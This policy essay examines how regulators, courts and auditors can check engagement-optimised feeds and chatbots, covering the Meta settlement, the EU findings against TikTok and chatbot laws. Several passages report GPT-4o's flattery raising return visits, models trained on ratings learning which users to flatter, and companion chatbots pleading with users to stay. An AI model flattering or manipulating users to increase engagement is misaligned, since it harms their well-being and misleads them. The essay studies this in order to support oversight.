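People outside a company can see how its feed or chatbot behaves, but only the company has the experimental results that could show whether a change helped or harmed its users. The public learned from leaked internal documents how Facebook had weighted comments in 2018, and OpenAI disclosed that some testers had doubts about GPT-4o. Regulators, courts and auditors can demand such records instead of waiting for a leak or an admission. They can also set the same limits for every competitor, which matters if a company that gave up engagement on its own would lose users to the others.

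### The argument from competition

In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta writes that when teenagers face restrictions on one app, "they simply move to another". As a case for industry-wide rules, the argument needs four premises:

1. Giving up a practice that increases engagement costs a company use or revenue.
2. Rivals that keep the practice pick up much of what the company loses.
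3. Better quality doesn't make up for the loss soon enough to matter to the company.
4. Rivals won't give up the practice voluntarily.

If all four are true, each company will keep the practice even if all of them would be happy to drop it together.

Restraint doesn't always reduce use or revenue, however. Facebook eventually gained visits by sending fewer notifications, and Google reports that showing fewer ads helped its business. People in those companies' experiments could have left for a rival at any time, so the results reflect the competition at the time.

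But such gains can take a year or more. Suppose, for illustration, that removing clickbait costs a company 2% of a year's revenue in the first year and adds 1% in each later year. The company breaks even at the end of the third year. If it judges the change after 12 months, it will bring the clickbait back, even if it has no competitors. The problem in this case is that the company judges the change too early, and publishing long-run results may do more to correct that than an industry-wide rule.

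The argument for outside checks is stronger when people keep returning to something that harms them. GPT-4o's flattery reportedly raised return visits, and OpenAI's later push for more daily users came with a warning about competitors. If the harm never reduces use or revenue, a longer experiment won't change the company's decision. The same is true of harm to people who don't use the product.

Meta has an interest in claiming that teenagers switch apps, and it gives no figures for how many do. The American Enterprise Institute's *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* points out that matching limits on YouTube and TikTok would reduce any competitive disadvantage to Meta.

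### What an outsider can ask for

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), by 16 experts whom the Knight-Georgetown Institute brought together, proposes legal duties for platforms. The last column below adds a limitation of each duty.

| Duty | What outsiders would learn or gain | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the ranking's input data and weights | How the platform trades comments against quality | Producers can use the weights too |
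| Publish the metrics for judging product teams | What staff have a reason to maximise | Managers can apply pressure informally |
| Run holdouts of 12 months or more, and publish audited results | Whether gains last | Held-out users see the same producers' posts, so producers' adaptation stays hidden |
| Offer a choice of feeds, at least one of them optimised for long-term value | Control over what they see | Most people keep the default |

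Moehring and colleagues examined the disclosures that EU law already required and found that only TikTok and Snap gave any information about how they weighted signals. No platform disclosed the metrics it used to judge its recommender or the teams behind it. X has since published its weights, so publishing weights is clearly feasible.

The team metrics may be the most revealing item. Facebook could have published every weight in its "meaningful social interactions" formula without revealing that staff would hold back a fix if it materially reduced that metric.

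Holdouts need an independent audit because a company can design one that is unlikely to find anything. Suppose 60% of users are active each week, and the company compares a holdout group with its many millions of other users. A holdout of 10,000 people gives it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.4 percentage points, while a holdout of a million gives it the same chance of detecting 0.14 points. An auditor should ask about the group's size and the planned measurements before the results come in.

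Requiring companies to disclose everything can also be unhelpful. Minnesota passed a law in 2024 that requires platforms to disclose all product experiments on more than 1,000 users. A platform that runs 10,000 of these a year would have to report about 27 a day, and readers would struggle to find the few that matter.

Georgetown Law (2025) published 17 recommendations on chatbot sycophancy, written by former officials of US consumer protection agencies. On incentives, the officials recommend that companies name the executives responsible for the problem, document who authorised each release, and count safety in staff performance reviews. They also recommend that executive pay not reward sycophantic design that raises retention at the expense of safety.

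Other recommendations would produce new evidence. For example, companies would audit their training data to see whether it rewards flattery, and test whether a longer memory makes an assistant more sycophantic. The memory test would be especially useful because a model trained on user ratings can learn which users to flatter.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) listed open questions about the GPT-4o update, including who authorised it, what safety score it needed for release, and how OpenAI tested its corrections. An auditor could ask any company these three questions after a bad launch.

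### The European cases against TikTok and Meta

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places special duties on platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains the two most relevant here: Article 34 requires platforms to assess the risks their design creates, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective steps to reduce those risks.

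The European Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. In February it objected to infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations, and in July it addressed the protection of minors. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum fine is 6% of global turnover, or about $11 billion if TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, earned the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

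The third set, from 6 November, most directly addresses the metric. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the subject is sadness or body image. This is the feedback loop from the football example, but with more harmful material.

In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Martin (2026) reports that officials described the accusation as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. They also said TikTok had identified some of the risks in its own assessments but had not analysed them properly. TikTok can still contest the findings.

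In May 2024 the Commission also opened an investigation into Facebook and Instagram that covers addictive design and rabbit holes. If the officials are right that the TikTok finding was the first of its kind, the Commission had made no similar finding about Meta's ranking by that point.

### The American trials

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman, as Common Dreams reported in *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). Her case was about addictive design, and the verdict was worth $6 million. A judge refused to overturn it in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta appealed in July. The verdict gives companies a financial reason to avoid designs that encourage compulsive use, though it sets no limit on any metric.

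In the largest case, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general of states, territories and the District of Columbia. The settlement came before a verdict, eight days after the trial opened in Oakland in August, and Meta did not admit wrongdoing. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* puts the cost at between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion. The main terms apply to users under 18.

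| Term | Metric or design choice it reaches |
|---|---|
| Two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, unless a parent allows more | Time spent |
| No feeds from midnight to 6 a.m., and most notifications muted from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. | Time spent and return visits |
| Like counts hidden by default | Likes as a reward for posting |
| An option to turn off autoplay and personalised ranking | The feed's design, if the teenager or a parent chooses to change it |

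Direct messages don't count towards the two-hour cap, and infinite scroll remains. *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, objects that Meta can still use behavioural data to hold teenagers' attention. The settlement therefore caps the proxy metric for one group of users but lets Meta keep optimising for it below the cap.

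New Mexico's attorney general also says the settlement leaves out protections his state had won at trial (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). A related judgment in New Mexico cost Meta nearly $1 billion in August, according to EPIC.

About $5 billion of the settlement depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar restrictions and making their own payments. If they do, Meta must also tighten its daily limit and extend the overnight block (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). This partly answers the argument from competition, because Meta has to accept only the basic limits unless its rivals accept restrictions too.

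An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents, but the audits end after five years, while most of the terms last for ten. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, quoted by Bansal and Hendrix, thinks the states will have to keep the reports confidential, so parents and researchers may never see whether the limits worked.

### State rules on feeds and chatbots

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act and New York's SAFE for Kids Act restrict the personal data that platforms can use to rank feeds for minors. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules, and she proposed draft rules in September 2025. That month, a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default.

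Removing personalisation may reduce use without improving what people see, as in Facebook's 2020 test of chronological order. Moehring and colleagues also warn that chronological feeds reward spam. They would still make non-personalised feeds the default for minors on any platform that doesn't know enough about what has long-term value for them.

Laws on companion chatbots mostly concern safety procedures and warnings. New York's has applied since November 2025 and California's since January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users during long conversations that the chatbot is not human. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours. California requires the same for users known to be minors, along with a suggestion to take a break.

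An early draft of California's law would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage more use, but legislators removed those restrictions. A three-hour reminder doesn't prevent a companion chatbot from pleading with someone to stay after four exchanges.

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. They asked for safety tests before release, independent audits, recall procedures, and the separation of revenue decisions from safety decisions. Like Georgetown Law's recommendations, these requests concern training and launch decisions, which the companion laws hardly address. The letter isn't binding, but the attorneys general can sue under their states' consumer protection laws.

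### Free expression, weak evidence and new proxies

In the United States, rules on ranking may conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that some observers think Meta agreed to terms that courts would have struck down if a law had imposed them. For example, the settlement requires hidden like counts, a requirement that an appeals court had blocked.

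Disclosure rules face the same problem. A federal appeals court found that California probably violated the First Amendment by requiring platforms to disclose their policies on hate speech and misinformation. But a judge ruling on California's feed law in 2024 distinguished ranking that expresses a point of view from functional choices such as optimising for time spent. Holdout results seem closer to the functional kind. The weight on a quality signal is harder to classify, because it reflects a judgement about which content is good.

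The causal evidence is also weaker than the sums of money suggest. A verdict about one young woman doesn't establish how an app affects the average user, and a settlement establishes even less. Much of the research on heavy use, including the ChatGPT studies, reports correlations. This is a good reason for caution about banning a design, but also a reason for disclosure, because the companies can run the experiments that would show whether a design causes harm. For example, Meta could survey teenagers in a year-long holdout and compare their well-being with that of other teenagers.

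Finally, any rule with a number in it creates a new proxy metric. Meta could meet a two-hour limit while making those two hours more compulsive, or while teenagers spend a third hour on another app. Executives whose bonuses depend on few reported incidents of sycophancy have a reason to make reporting difficult. Even "long-term value" can be gamed, because Moehring and colleagues let each platform choose how to measure it, so a platform could pick a survey question that its current feed does well on.

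Rules about specific features, such as requiring autoplay to be off by default, are harder to game in this way, but companies can replace the feature with another that has the same effect. An auditor can make gaming harder by choosing some of the measurements and not announcing them in advance. For a feed, these could include survey questions that the company has never used in its ranking. For a chatbot, the auditor could write new test conversations for each release.
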